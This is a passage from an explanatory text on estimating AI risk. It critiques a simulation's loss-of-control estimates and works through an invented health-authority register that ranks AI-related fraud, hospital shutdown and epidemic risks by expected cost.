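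The simulation draws a value for every input and adds up the weighted capabilities (D) and the weighted protections (R). It then puts the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(D − R − T)))

T sets where risk starts to rise quickly, and k sets how steeply it rises. Across 10,000 runs, the median risk for the AI models of the time was 1 in 60.5 million. When Wiser Human raised the capabilities and left the protections unchanged, the median rose to 14.5%, and individual runs ranged from 1.2% to 81%.

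The size of these apparent probabilities depends heavily on k, and no data on loss of control determine what k should be. Halving k replaces the odds with their square root. With all the judgements unchanged, the median for the models of the time would rise from 1 in 60.5 million to about 1 in 7,800, while the risk for the more capable models would only double, from 14.5% to 29%. Running the simulation thousands of times captures uncertainty about the inputs but not about the formula.

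Wiser Human compared its simulation results with the accident limits for nuclear plants and aircraft, and found that the risk from AI models of the time was lower than both limits. The comparison isn't valid, because those limits are frequencies per reactor-year or flight hour, while the simulation's output doesn't refer to any period of time and its link to real events hasn't been tested. Wiser Human acknowledges that its inputs are subjective and its formula is simple. The simulation is more useful for finding out why people disagree, since two users can compare their inputs and see which ones change the result most.

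### A worked register of three AI risks

Suppose a regional health authority lists three risks (all figures here are invented). Its accounts show 12 payments to AI-assisted fraudsters in the past two years, of €2,000 to €5,000 each. An expert estimates a 1–10% chance of an AI-enabled shutdown of the hospital network over five years, at a cost of €40 million to €60 million. A colleague calls an AI-enabled epidemic "very unlikely" and expects it would cost the region €10 billion to €50 billion.

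The first step is to express everything per year. Twelve frauds in two years is 6 a year, but a somewhat higher or lower rate could produce the same count by chance, so the 90% confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 9.7. For the shutdown, the usual conversion from a probability to a frequency gives 0.002 to 0.021 a year.

The colleague didn't say what period "very unlikely" covers or which table defines it. The US and UK tables end this category at 20%, and the IPCC's extends down to zero. If the colleague could have meant any period of a year or more, the rate is between 0 and 0.22 a year. Even this range may be too narrow, because many of Budescu's readers put "very unlikely" above its official limit.

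Multiplying the lower limits together, and then the upper limits, gives the expected cost:

| Risk | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 3.5–9.7 | €2,000–€5,000 | €7,000–€49,000 |
| Hospital shutdown | 0.002–0.021 | €40–60 million | €80,000–€1.26 million |
| AI-enabled epidemic | 0–0.22 | €10–50 billion | €0–€11 billion |

Fraud is clearly more frequent than the other two. The frequency ranges for the shutdown and the epidemic overlap, so the authority can't tell which is more likely. The shutdown has a higher expected cost than fraud, because its lowest value is above fraud's highest. The epidemic can't be ranked against either by expected cost, because it might cost nothing or might cost more than everything else combined.

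If the authority left the epidemic out of the total because its rating is so uninformative, the register would show an expected cost of €87,000 to €1.3 million a year, as if the epidemic had a probability of zero. An accurate total would be "at least €87,000, with no useful upper limit". The Center's workbook reports the highest risk level instead of adding risks up. This prevents averaging from hiding a severe risk, but ten risks at level 4 produce the same result as one.

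A better solution is to ask the colleague what period she had in mind and which probabilities would surprise her. Suppose she says she meant the next five years and a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The rate is then 0.00002 to 0.002 a year, and the expected cost is €200,000 to €100 million. If the authority had used the midpoint of the US range for "very unlikely" (12.5%), its probability would have been more than twelve times her upper limit.

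| Pair | Larger expected cost, using only the word | Larger expected cost, after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and shutdown | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Fraud and epidemic | Unknown | Epidemic |
| Shutdown and epidemic | Unknown | Unknown |

The top of the colleague's range is still a hundred times the bottom, but the range is enough to rank the epidemic above fraud. The total becomes €290,000 to €102 million a year. Almost all of the upper figure comes from the risk that the authority nearly left out.

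The authority doesn't need an exact probability to rank the epidemic above the shutdown as well. The shutdown's expected cost is at most €1.26 million a year. An epidemic costing at least €10 billion has a higher expected cost if its chance over five years is more than about 1 in 1,600. The authority can ask its experts whether they can rule out a lower chance based on the evidence. If they can't, it should leave the two risks unranked.
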